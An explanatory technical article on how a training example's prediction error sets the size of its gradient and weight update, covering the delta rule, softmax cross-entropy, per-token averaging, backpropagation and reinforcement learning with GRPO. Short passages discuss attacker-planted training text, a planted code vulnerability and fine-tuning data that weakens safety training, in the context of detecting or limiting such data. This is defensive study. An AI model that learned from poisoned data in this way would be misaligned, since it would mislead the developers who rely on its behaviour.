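# How much a training example changes a model's parameters, given its prediction error

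## One training step and the meaning of prediction error

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeated correction. A computer runs the network on an example, compares the prediction with the right answer, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that makes the prediction less wrong. In the simplest networks, a larger error produces a larger change. In the networks behind current chatbots, the size of the change depends partly on the error, but also on the input, the other examples in the same step, and the rule that converts corrections into new weights. Later examples can reinforce the change or undo it.

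Developers often train on data that contains examples they don't want the model to learn from, such as mislabeled examples, text that an attacker planted, or bad habits that nobody noticed. If the size of the prediction error determines how much the model learns from an example, then a developer who can control the error has some control over how much the model learns from these examples.

### From a piece of text to new weights

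A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. People don't need to label the correct answers for training. As course slides from Vassar College (2025) explain, the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text, which is why this training is called self-supervised.

Take the context "The cat sat on the", and pretend that the model knows only four tokens: "floor", "mat", "roof" and "moon". (Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands or more.) The text continues with "mat". The network converts the context into one raw score per token, its logits, say 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

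$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

That gives probabilities of 0.644 for "floor", 0.237 for "mat", 0.087 for "roof" and 0.032 for "moon". The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct token's probability. The correct token here is "mat", so the loss is −ln 0.237, or 1.44.

Next comes the gradient. For every weight in the network, the computer works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and the gradient is the list of all these slopes. Each weight then takes a small step against its own slope:

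$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{slope}$$

The learning rate is a small number the developer picks. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight whose slope is 0.5 falls by 0.005.

The simplest possible model has no layers, and its four weights are the four logits. The slopes of the loss are then the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token, which gives 0.644, −0.763, 0.087 and 0.032. One training step with learning rate 0.1 raises the logit for "mat" from 1 to 1.076 and lowers the other three. After the step, the softmax gives "mat" a probability of 0.261 instead of 0.237, and the loss drops from 1.44 to 1.34. A real model does the same thing through billions of weights, most of them many layers away from the output.

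This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It is "stochastic" because each step estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data. The sample is usually a batch of several examples whose corrections are averaged, because weights may fluctuate when a network trains on one item at a time (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The standard training loop for language models uses a different optimiser, AdamW, according to a chapter summary from the technical publisher Manning. AdamW rescales each weight's step based on its recent gradients, which makes the link between error and change much less direct. SGD is still the right place to start because that link is easiest to see there.

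Developers first train a model on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It can change every weight or only a few. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. On the language model GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. For example, a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), LoRA replaces the update to that matrix with the product of two thin matrices that together hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer.

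### Loss, missing probability, error vector

People use "error" for at least three quantities, and switching between them mid-argument leads to wrong conclusions about how much a model learns from an example.

Prediction error can mean either the loss or the missing probability, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Both fall to zero as p approaches 1, so they rank single predictions in the same order, but they differ greatly when the model is very wrong.

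| Probability of the correct token | Missing probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 9.21 |

Between the last two rows, the loss doubles but the missing probability barely changes, because it was already near its maximum. The model is therefore twice as wrong in the last row only if we measure error by the loss.

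The third quantity, the error vector, is the list of predicted probabilities minus the target, p − y, where the target y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. In the cat example it is (0.644, −0.763, 0.087, 0.032), the same four numbers that served as slopes for the crude model. The size of the entry for "mat" is the missing probability. The other entries show how the misplaced probability was divided among the wrong tokens, which both single-number measures leave out.

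Suppose that in a second context "mat" again gets 0.237, but the other three tokens split the remaining 0.763 evenly, at about 0.254 each. The loss is the same as before, but the error vector is now (0.254, −0.763, 0.254, 0.254). All three wrong tokens get the same small downward push, whereas in the first context most of the push was on "floor", to which the model had given a high probability.

In fine-tuning, an "example" is usually a whole response of many tokens, and its loss is an average over them. A response can therefore have a low average loss even if the model gave a few of its tokens very low probability.

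### The delta rule

*Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes the oldest widely used error-driven rule, which is also the easiest to compute by hand. The rule trained Adaline, a machine that learned to sort simple patterns. An operator set a pattern on a four-by-four array of toggle switches, each of which sent +1 or −1 into the machine. Adaline multiplied each signal by an adjustable weight, added the results to a seventeenth weight on a constant input of +1, and showed the sum on a meter. The operator read off the difference between the desired reading and the actual one, then adjusted all 17 weights by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error, so that each weight's change removed one seventeenth of the error.

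In the notation of Milin, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping it simple*, with light changes, the rule for each weight is

$$\Delta w_i = \gamma \,(T - y)\, x_i$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $T$ the target, $y$ the actual output and $x_i$ the input on that line. Change equals learning rate times error times input. The field knows it as the delta rule, the Widrow–Hoff rule or the least mean square rule, and Milin and colleagues class it as a form of stochastic gradient descent.

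In one of Widrow and Hoff's experiments, the target meter reading for the letter T was +60. Suppose the needle stands at 26. The error is 34, the learning rate is 1/17, and every input is +1 or −1, so each weight changes by 34 / 17 = 2, upwards where the input is +1 and downwards where it is −1. Each of the 17 changes raises the reading by 2, so the needle moves up by 34, to 60. If the needle had stood at 43, the error would have been 17 and each weight would have changed by 1, half as much for half the error. If it had already stood at 60, the weights would not have changed.

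In this formula, the change in a weight depends on its input as well as the error. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, note that if the inputs are 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, a weight whose input is 0 does not change, however large the error.

Psychologists reached the same form from experiments on animals. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the association between a signal and a reward changes in proportion to the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected. Surprising rewards are therefore more effective than expected ones, as *Prediction errors, attention and associative learning* (Holland and Schiffino, 2016) puts it. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) called the model "nearly identical" to the Widrow-Hoff algorithm.

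Hence the intuition that an example already predicted correctly teaches nothing. Animal learning supplies its best-known illustration, the blocking effect that Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s. Once an animal has learned that a light signals food, a tone that now always accompanies the light acquires little or no association of its own, because the food no longer comes as a surprise. (The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain all of conditioning. Braun (2021), in *Lecture 09 Rescorla Wagner rule 2020*, credits it with many aspects of the experimental literature, but not all.)

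Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron rule, a contemporary of the delta rule, changes the weights only when the network's yes-or-no decision is wrong. The delta rule can change them even when the decision is right, because it compares the target with the raw sum instead of the decision. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College show the difference on a toy problem with four points, each to be sorted into +1 or −1. After 198 epochs, Adaline classifies every point correctly, but the mean squared error is still 0.36. For one point with a target of −1, the sum is −0.198, which has the correct sign but is still about 0.8 away from the target.

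Like Adaline, language models trained with the usual loss still learn from examples they already get right. If the correct word, "mat", is the model's top choice with a probability of 0.4, the error is still 0.6. The error never reaches zero, because the softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. The intuition can therefore hold only as a matter of degree. The more probability the model already gives the right answer, the less the example should teach it.

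### Three measures of change

"Teach" is no more precise than "error". How much an example teaches a model can mean the size of the gradient, the change in the weights or the change in what the model does, and an example can score low on one of these measures and high on another.

The gradient norm is the ordinary geometric length of the gradient, so two slopes of 3 and 4 give a norm of 5. It measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights before the update. The distance the weights move is the length of the difference between the old and new weights. Under plain SGD with a single example, this distance is the learning rate times the gradient norm, so a norm of 5 and a learning rate of 0.01 move the weights by 0.05. Most large models are not trained this way, and other optimisers can move the weights a sizeable distance even when the gradient is small.

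Change in behaviour is harder to measure, because it depends on which input pattern is tested. When Adaline's operator corrected the error of 34 on the letter T, each of the 17 weights moved by 2, a total distance of about 8.2, and the reading for the T rose by the full 34. For any other pattern, each input that matches the T adds 2 to the change in the reading, and each that differs subtracts 2. The reading therefore rises by 18 for a pattern that shares 13 of the 17 inputs with the T, but by only 2 for one that shares 9.

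Widrow and Lehr treated this spillover as the central problem of training. Their "minimal disturbance principle" is to correct the response to the current example while disturbing earlier responses as little as possible. They showed that the delta rule corrects a given error with the smallest possible weight change, but earlier responses can still change. Widrow and Hoff observed that if the operator trained Adaline on one pattern, then on a second, and then returned to the first, the error on the first would be small but not necessarily zero.

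Nobody can list all of a language model's possible inputs, so in practice evaluators judge its behaviour by its answers to the prompts they thought to try. The model's weights may change a lot without any visible change in those answers.

This matters when a fine-tuning set contains something harmful. Developers can remove the harmful examples, if they can find them and can do without whatever else those examples teach. The delta rule suggests that they could instead keep the examples and make them less surprising. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did roughly this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then dropping the instruction afterwards. The models then showed the trait much less. Their suggested explanation extends the delta rule's intuition to the model as a whole, in that a less surprising trait puts less pressure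 on training to change the model broadly. But they also found that some prompts could still bring out broadly bad behaviour in these models, so good behaviour under ordinary prompts does not show how much effect the training had. Does a model actually learn less from harmful examples when developers make them unsurprising during training?

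## From prediction error to the gradient at the model's output

An easily predicted example produces a smaller gradient at the model's output. The loss in the cat example is usually called cross-entropy. When a model turns its logits into probabilities with softmax and trains on cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is exactly the error vector, p − y.

### Deriving the error vector

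Let $c$ be the correct token. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss splits it into two terms:

$$L = -\ln p_c = -\ln \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now raise a single logit $z_i$ by a tiny amount. The first term changes only if $i$ is the correct token, and its slope is then −1. The slope of the second term is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. Adding the two gives

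$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

which is one entry of the error vector.

Keren, Sabato and Schuller (2016), in *Tunable Sensitivity to Large Errors in Neural Network Training*, derive the gradient at the correct token's logit in two steps, which shows why it never gets large. The first step is the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's probability. This is $-1/p_c$, or −10,000 when the probability is 0.0001. The second is the slope of that probability with respect to the logit. This is $p_c(1-p_c)$, or about 0.0001, because softmax is almost flat when a token is very unlikely. The product of the two slopes is −0.9999, because the small second slope cancels the large first one.

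The entries of the error vector sum to zero because the probabilities and the targets each sum to 1. *Gradient dissent in language model training and saturation* (Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish) accordingly splits the gradient into an attractive part of size $1 - p_c$, which raises the correct logit, and a repulsive part, which lowers each wrong logit in proportion to its probability.

### The length of the error vector

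Suppose that a model with three possible tokens predicts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first token is correct, the error vector, which is also the gradient at the model's output, is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Its length is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.37, and the loss is 0.36. If the second token is correct, the error vector is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), with a length of 1.07, and the loss is 1.61. The loss is 4.5 times larger in the second case, but the gradient is only 2.9 times longer. The gradient's length grows roughly in line with the total probability of the wrong tokens, which rises from 0.3 to 0.8, a factor of 2.7.

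Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove how closely. Write $m$ for the missing probability, $1 - p_c$. The correct token contributes $m^2$ to the squared length, and the wrong tokens contribute the squares of their own probabilities:

$$\|p-y\|^2 = m^2 + \sum_{i \neq c} p_i^2$$

The wrong tokens' probabilities sum to $m$. Since none of them is negative, their squares sum to at most $m^2$, which happens when one wrong token holds all the missing probability. The squares sum to the least when all $N-1$ wrong tokens have equal shares of $m/(N-1)$, and the sum is then $m^2/(N-1)$. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) Putting both extremes into the formula and taking square roots gives

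$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N-1}}\; m \;\le\; \|p-y\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\; m$$

With only two tokens, the bounds coincide, and the length is always about 1.41 times the missing probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the lower factor is practically 1, so the length can be anywhere from 1 to 1.41 times the missing probability. The two "mat" contexts from earlier had the same loss, but the gradient's length is 1.00 where most of the misplaced probability was on "floor" and 0.88 where the three wrong tokens shared it evenly.

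The gap between the bounds is wide enough that a prediction with a higher loss can have a shorter gradient. In a large vocabulary, a missing probability of 0.8 spread thinly over thousands of tokens gives a loss of 1.61 and a gradient length of about 0.80. A missing probability of 0.6 concentrated on a single wrong token gives a loss of 0.92 and a length of 0.85. The reversal disappears if we measure length by adding up the absolute values of the entries, as *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. By that measure, the error vector's length is exactly $2m$, however the wrong tokens divide the probability.

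| Probability of the correct token | Missing probability | Loss | Gradient length, large vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

When the missing probability $m$ is small, the loss $-\ln(1-m)$ is close to $m$, because it expands to $m + m^2/2 + m^3/3 + \dots$ and the later terms are negligible. As $m$ approaches 1, the loss grows without limit, but the length of the gradient at the logits never exceeds √2.

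Lowering the loss on an example does not always shrink its gradient much. If a developer raises the probability of a harmful token from 0.0001 to 0.01, the loss halves from 9.2 to 4.6, but the missing probability (1 minus the token's probability) falls by only about 1%. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.68 but cuts the missing probability by a factor of 50.

### Squared error

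The delta rule behaves differently because it comes from a different loss, the squared error. If a model outputs a number $f$ and the target is $T$, this loss is $\frac{1}{2}(f-T)^2$, and its slope with respect to the output is $f - T$. An error of 1,000 therefore gives a slope 1,000 times as large as an error of 1. The size of the slope has no limit, as *Distribution Learning for Molecular Regression* (2024) points out, because the output can be any number. One badly mistyped target can therefore outweigh hundreds of ordinary examples.

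Cross-entropy can remove most of this sensitivity even when the task is to predict a number. In *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) divided the range of possible answers into bins and trained a softmax over them. For both losses, they bounded the size of the weight gradient by a network-dependent factor times a measure of error. That measure is $|f - T|$ for squared error, and for the bins it is the total absolute difference between predicted and target probabilities, which cannot exceed 2. They preferred targets spread over several neighbouring bins. A target with all its probability in one bin keeps pushing the logits towards extremes, which is likely to increase the network-dependent factor. Language models normally train on such targets, with all the probability on one correct token, so a bounded gradient at the logits does not guarantee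 a small gradient in the weights.

The contrast also depends on what the squared error is applied to. Early neural networks often used it on probabilities instead of plain numbers. With two tokens and a softmax, half the sum of the squared errors has a slope of $-2p_c m^2$ with respect to the correct logit. That is −0.25 at a probability of 0.5, but only −0.0002 at 0.0001. The flat part of the softmax is still there, and nothing cancels it, so the model gets almost no correction when it is most wrong. Keren and colleagues cite studies going back to 1988 that found faster learning with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy sits between the two kinds of squared error, since its gradient neither explodes nor vanishes when the error is large. (Some later losses deliberately make it vanish, in order to ignore suspicious examples.)

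### One bad token in a long response

Everything so far concerns a single token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) writes the loss of a whole sequence as the sum of its next-token losses. Developers usually look at the average per token, and many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of that average.

Two responses can have the same average loss but different prediction errors. Suppose the model gave 98 tokens of a 100-token response a probability of 0.99 and the other two a probability of 0.001, and gave every token of a second 100-token response a probability of 0.862. Both responses have an average loss of 0.148. In the first, two tokens account for 93% of the loss, and each has an error vector at least 0.999 long, while no token in the second has a missing probability above 0.14. The missing probability adds up to 3.0 in the first response and 13.8 in the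 second, because most of the first response's loss comes from two tokens whose missing probability is already near its maximum of 1.

Averages of this kind can hide a mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examined pairs of sequences whose average losses grew closer as the sequences got longer, both in theory and on Google's Gemma 3 model. This happens mainly because averaging dilutes a few errors among many good predictions. *MesaNet* (2025) raises a related problem with comparing models by their average loss. Early tokens tend to have quite different losses from late ones, and an average that weights all positions equally can hide where in a text two models differ.

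*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) therefore looks at individual tokens. It compares two prompts that differ in only a few words, which it calls pivotal tokens, and checks whether those tokens account for the difference in perplexity. The same check would suit harmful training data, because in a file of ordinary code with one planted vulnerability, the average loss is a poor measure of how well the model predicted the vulnerable line.

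### Rewards as multipliers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward scores them. There is no correct token to compare with, so the token that the model happened to produce takes that place in $y$. A number called the advantage, $A$, then says how much better or worse the response scored than expected. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, write the loss for a token $s$ as $-A \ln p_s$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is

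$$A\,(p - y)$$

A positive advantage raises the logit of the token the model produced, and a negative one lowers it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La et al., 2025) shows that the advantage also sets the size and direction of one training response's effect on the probability of other responses.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, calculates the advantage by comparing several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times, and the two correct answers get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer has that answer's advantage. If the model produced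 the token with probability 0.2 in the three-token example above, the gradient has length 1.85 when the answer is correct, and length 0.62 in the opposite direction when it is wrong. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero, and the reward produces no gradient however improbable the tokens were.

GRPO's multiplier also includes a correction for how much the model has changed since it generated the responses and a term that keeps it close to a reference model. Yang and colleagues note that the multiplier is approximately equal to the advantage in most cases. Since the advantage is the same for every token in a response, the missing probability determines how the response's gradient is divided among its tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that tokens with a probability below 0.2 dominate the update.

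A longer gradient on an improbable token does not simply make that token more likely at the expense of all the rest. YSS and colleagues derive what happens to every other token $i$ after a small step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta p_i \approx \eta A\, p_i \left( \sum_j p_j^2 - p_s - p_i \right)$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the squares sum to 0.54. If the second token has a positive advantage, the first token loses probability, because 0.2 + 0.7 is more than 0.54. The third gains probability, because 0.2 + 0.1 is less than 0.54. Its logit also falls, but much less than the first token's. The same happens in ordinary training, where $A$ is 1. When YSS and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems using only rewarded tokens that were improbable in this sense, its text became increasingly random and its rewards collapsed.

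Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, can use a different multiplier. In the version that Shao and colleagues study, the student writes a response, both models score each token, and the gap between their log-probabilities multiplies the error vector. In one of their runs, the 10% of tokens with the largest gaps accounted for 74.6% of the summed gradient lengths. If both models give a token a probability of 0.01, the gap and the gradient are zero, even though the student's loss on that token in ordinary training would be 4.61. Ordinary training has no teacher probabilities that could help identify tokens that were surprising only by chance.

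### Surprise with nothing to learn

A model that predicts a fair coin can do no better than give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Even then, heads gives an error vector of (−0.5, 0.5) and tails gives (0.5, −0.5), each of length 0.71, so training keeps changing the model without improving it. With a learning rate of 0.1 on the logits, one toss of heads moves the model's probability of heads from 0.500 to 0.525, and a toss of tails then moves it to 0.499.

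In general, let $q$ be the true probabilities in a given context. The target $y$ varies from one draw to the next, but its average is $q$, so the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p - y\,] = p - q$$

The average gradient is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are the true ones. If the true probabilities in the three-token example match the model's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the individual gradients have an average length of 0.59 but average to zero. The average loss is still 0.80, the entropy of the outcomes, and no model can do better without more information about the context.

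Such a model meets a stricter condition than ordinary calibration, although people often call it perfectly calibrated. Ordinary calibration requires only that, for example, about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence come true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that cross-entropy training naturally produces this kind of calibration, because a model has not reached a minimum if rescaling its probabilities would lower the loss. They also point out that a model with no knowledge of the language can pass their calibration test by giving every string the same probability. That model still has a great deal to learn, because the gradients cancel in every context only if the probabilities are right in every context.

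Real training data contains plenty of text that is nearly random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of configuration files full of randomly generated access keys and hashes, which are very hard to predict but contain almost no structure that a model could reuse elsewhere. Wrong labels also make examples hard to predict. In controlled experiments in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), the examples with the highest loss or the largest gradient norm were overwhelmingly ones with corrupted labels.

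The gradients cancel only when each example is a new random draw. An access key is a fixed string, so if it appears many times in the training set, its gradients all point towards that string and the model can memorise it. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.90 on any one person's birthday. It can still learn the date through repetition. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

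Consistent bad behaviour doesn't cancel out like noise. Suppose that 5% of the training responses to some kind of request contain an insult at a certain point. The average gradient there pushes the probability of the insult up until the model gives it 5%. Each insult then still has a missing probability of 0.95, and its large upward push on the logit balances the small downward pushes from the other 95% of responses. The model no longer learns anything new from the insults, but they keep the behaviour in place. If the developer removed them, the remaining responses would drive the probability of an insult towards zero.

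## From the output gradient to the gradient of the weights

The error vector is the gradient at the model's output, but training changes the weights, most of which affect the logits only through many later layers. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient of the weights from the error vector. For each weight, it multiplies the rate at which the weight changes each logit by that logit's entry in the error vector, then adds the products.

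Take the three-token example in which the first token is correct and the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Suppose that raising a certain weight moves the three logits at rates of 2, −1 and 0.5. The slope of the loss for that weight is 2 × (−0.3) + (−1) × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or −0.75. The table of these rates for every logit and every weight is the Jacobian, $J$, and the gradient for all the weights $\theta$ is

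$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top (p - y)$$

The symbol $\top$ (transpose) turns the table on its side, so that each row belongs to one weight.

If the model predicted a token perfectly, the error vector would be zero, and so would the slope for every weight. Otherwise the gradient also depends on the Jacobian, which changes with the input. In another context with the same error vector, the same weight might move the logits a tenth as fast, and its slope would be −0.075. A weight that moves all three logits equally has a slope of zero however wrong the prediction is, because the entries of the error vector sum to zero.

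### The last layer

The last layer of a language model starts from a list of numbers that represents the context, the hidden vector $h$. Each token has its own row of weights in a matrix $W$, and its logit is the sum of those weights times the entries of $h$. The slope for a single weight is then one error times one input, as in the delta rule, and the gradient norm for the whole matrix is a product of two lengths:

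$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = (p_i - y_i)\,h_j, \qquad \|\nabla_W L\| = \|p-y\|\,\|h\|$$

Adaline's 17 inputs were always +1 or −1, so its input vector always had length √17, and only the error could make one correction larger than another. Hidden vectors can differ in length, so an example that the model predicts much better can still have the larger gradient. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7, the error vector has length 0.37, and $h$ has length 10, so the gradient norm is 3.7. In a second context, the model gives the correct token a probability of only 0.2, the error vector has length 1.07, and $h$ has length 2, so the gradient norm is 2.1.

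*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (Tran, Dinh and Fioretto, 2021) uses this product to explain why some groups of people lose more accuracy than others when training limits the size of each person's gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, trained on a bank's customer data, longer input vectors tended to come with larger gradients, though the correlation weakened as training went on. The effect is probably milder in the last layer of a current language model, because most of these models rescale the hidden vector just before the output, which keeps its length within a fairly narrow range.

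### Deeper layers

To get the gradient for earlier weights, backpropagation first works out how the loss changes with $h$. If $w_i$ is the row of output weights for token $i$ and $c$ is the correct token, this is

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_i p_i w_i - w_c$$

which is the average of all the tokens' rows, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the correct token's row. It is small if the tokens that the model favours have nearly the same rows as the correct one. Suppose that the model divides its probability equally between "mat", which is correct, and "rug", and that the rows for these two words are only 0.1 apart. The gradient at $h$ then has length 0.05. If the model had divided its probability between "mat" and "moon", with rows 10 apart, the length would be 5. The error vector has length 0.71 in both cases, so the same error produces a gradient 100 times larger for the layers below.

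Below the output layer, the gradient also depends on the slope of each unit's activation function. Many older networks used tanh, whose output levels off near −1 and 1. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0, about 0.01 at an input of 3, and about 0.0002 at an input of 5. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope, so when a unit is on the flat part of the curve, almost no gradient passes through it to the weights behind it, and the unit is called saturated.

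Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017), in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, gave this as the reason some training samples had a high loss but a very small gradient. They wanted to train more often on samples with large gradients, but in one of their tests, using the gradient was over 100 times slower than using the loss. To see whether the loss was a fair substitute, they calculated both for the first 20,000 training samples on several datasets, sorted the samples by gradient norm and plotted the loss. Samples with a large gradient always had a high loss. The samples with a high loss and a very small gradient came from Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The model there was an LSTM, an older type of network that uses tanh units, and it predicted each word from the previous 20.

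Saturation can't be the whole explanation if the norm covered all the weights. The output layer comes after the tanh units, so the norm of its gradient is still the length of the error vector times the length of $h$. For the total norm to be very small, those samples must have had short hidden vectors as well.

### The gradient norm of a single example

Training software normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Running backpropagation separately for each example would give the individual gradients, but it is very slow in practice, because the hardware is efficient only when it processes many examples at once. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, noticed that the product of two lengths from the last layer also holds for every other layer of a standard network. If $\delta^{(i)}$ is the gradient at the output of layer $i$, before its activation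 function, and $h^{(i-1)}$ is the layer's input, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2 = \sum_i \|\delta^{(i)}\|^2 \,\|h^{(i-1)}\|^2$$

Ordinary backpropagation already computes both vectors, $\delta$ and the layer's input, for each example. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries, but computing its norm with the formula requires squaring only 8,192 numbers. If a network's only earlier layer has a $\delta$ of length 0.5 and an input of length 6, it contributes (0.5 × 6)² = 9 to the squared norm. If the last layer contributes 3.74² = 14, the norm for the example is √23, or about 4.8.

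Goodfellow's formula assumes that each example passes through each weight matrix once. A language model applies the same matrices at every position in a text, so the gradient of a response is a sum over positions. For one layer, the squared norm of that sum is

$$\Big\| \sum_t \delta_t h_t^\top \Big\|^2 = \sum_s \sum_t (\delta_s \cdot \delta_t)(h_s \cdot h_t)$$

The terms with $s = t$ are the same as Goodfellow's. The other terms compare each position with every other position. A response of 100 tokens has 9,900 of them, and they can be positive or negative.

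### Adding and cancelling within a response

The cross terms determine whether the gradients from different tokens of a response reinforce each other. Suppose a text contains the results of two tosses of a fair coin in nearly identical contexts, and $h$ has length 10 both times. Each toss has a gradient of length 7.1 in the last layer. If both tosses are heads, the gradients point the same way and their average also has length 7.1. If one is heads and the other tails, the average is zero, although the loss is the same in both cases. When a bad habit recurs in similar contexts throughout a response, its gradients reinforce each other as they do for two heads.

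Developers usually average the gradient over the tokens of a response, so any cancellation between tokens makes the gradients of long responses smaller. *LESS* (2024), which selects fine-tuning data by its gradients, found that examples with longer completions had smaller gradient norms, so selecting by unnormalized gradients favoured much shorter texts. It suggests that each token's gradient is the sum of a part common to the whole response and independent noise, which averages out over more tokens, but it doubts that the noise is really independent.

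*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the norm of the averaged gradient fell approximately as 1/log *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. This is a factor of 3 between 10 tokens and 1,000. If the token gradients were unrelated, the norm would fall as 1/√*T*, a factor of 10 over the same range, so the token gradients of a response seem to share part of their direction. The measured rate also implies that adding up the token losses instead of averaging them creates the opposite bias, because the gradient of the 1,000-token response would be about 33 times larger than that of the 10-token one.

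In a long response, averaging also shrinks one badly predicted token's contribution to the gradient, as it does to the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that, in an extreme case, a model can copy a long sequence incorrectly while its average loss approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. If the Jacobian is bounded, the gradient approaches zero too, so training barely corrects the mistake.

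The bias towards short responses affects methods for finding harmful data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. It scores each example by how far its update moves the weights towards those of a harmful model and away from those of a safe one. When the raw updates were used, examples with short responses tended to score higher, even though they did not always do more damage. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the update in each part of the network by its magnitude, so that only its direction affected the score.

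### Improbable tokens in reinforcement learning

Although many other things influence the gradient, Yang and colleagues found that in a real model its norm over all the weights was, on average, roughly proportional to the missing probability. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model with about 7 billion weights, on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They sorted the tokens of its responses into four bands of probability, from below 0.25 to above 0.75, and averaged the results over 10 random batches.

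They then took a training step with only the tokens from the lowest band. Probabilities across all four bands changed in nearly the same pattern as after a step with every token, whereas a step with only the tokens of probability above 0.75 produced a very different pattern. Tokens above 0.75 changed more after a step that left them out than after a step that used only them. Because the improbable tokens dominated the full step, it often moved the probable ones in the wrong direction. The full step should have raised the probability of every token above 0.75 with a positive advantage, but it did so for slightly fewer than half of them.

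Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

$$\alpha\, p + (1 - \alpha)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With their value of 0.3 for the puzzles, a token with probability 0.1 keeps 73% of its advantage and one with probability 0.9 keeps 97%. If the gradient is proportional to the missing probability, the first token's gradient was 9 times as large as the second's before the change and is 6.8 times as large after it, so the correction is mild. The other remedy, Lopti, updates the model on tokens with a probability of at most 0.5 first and on the rest afterwards. The second update can then repair some of the damage that the first did to the probable tokens.

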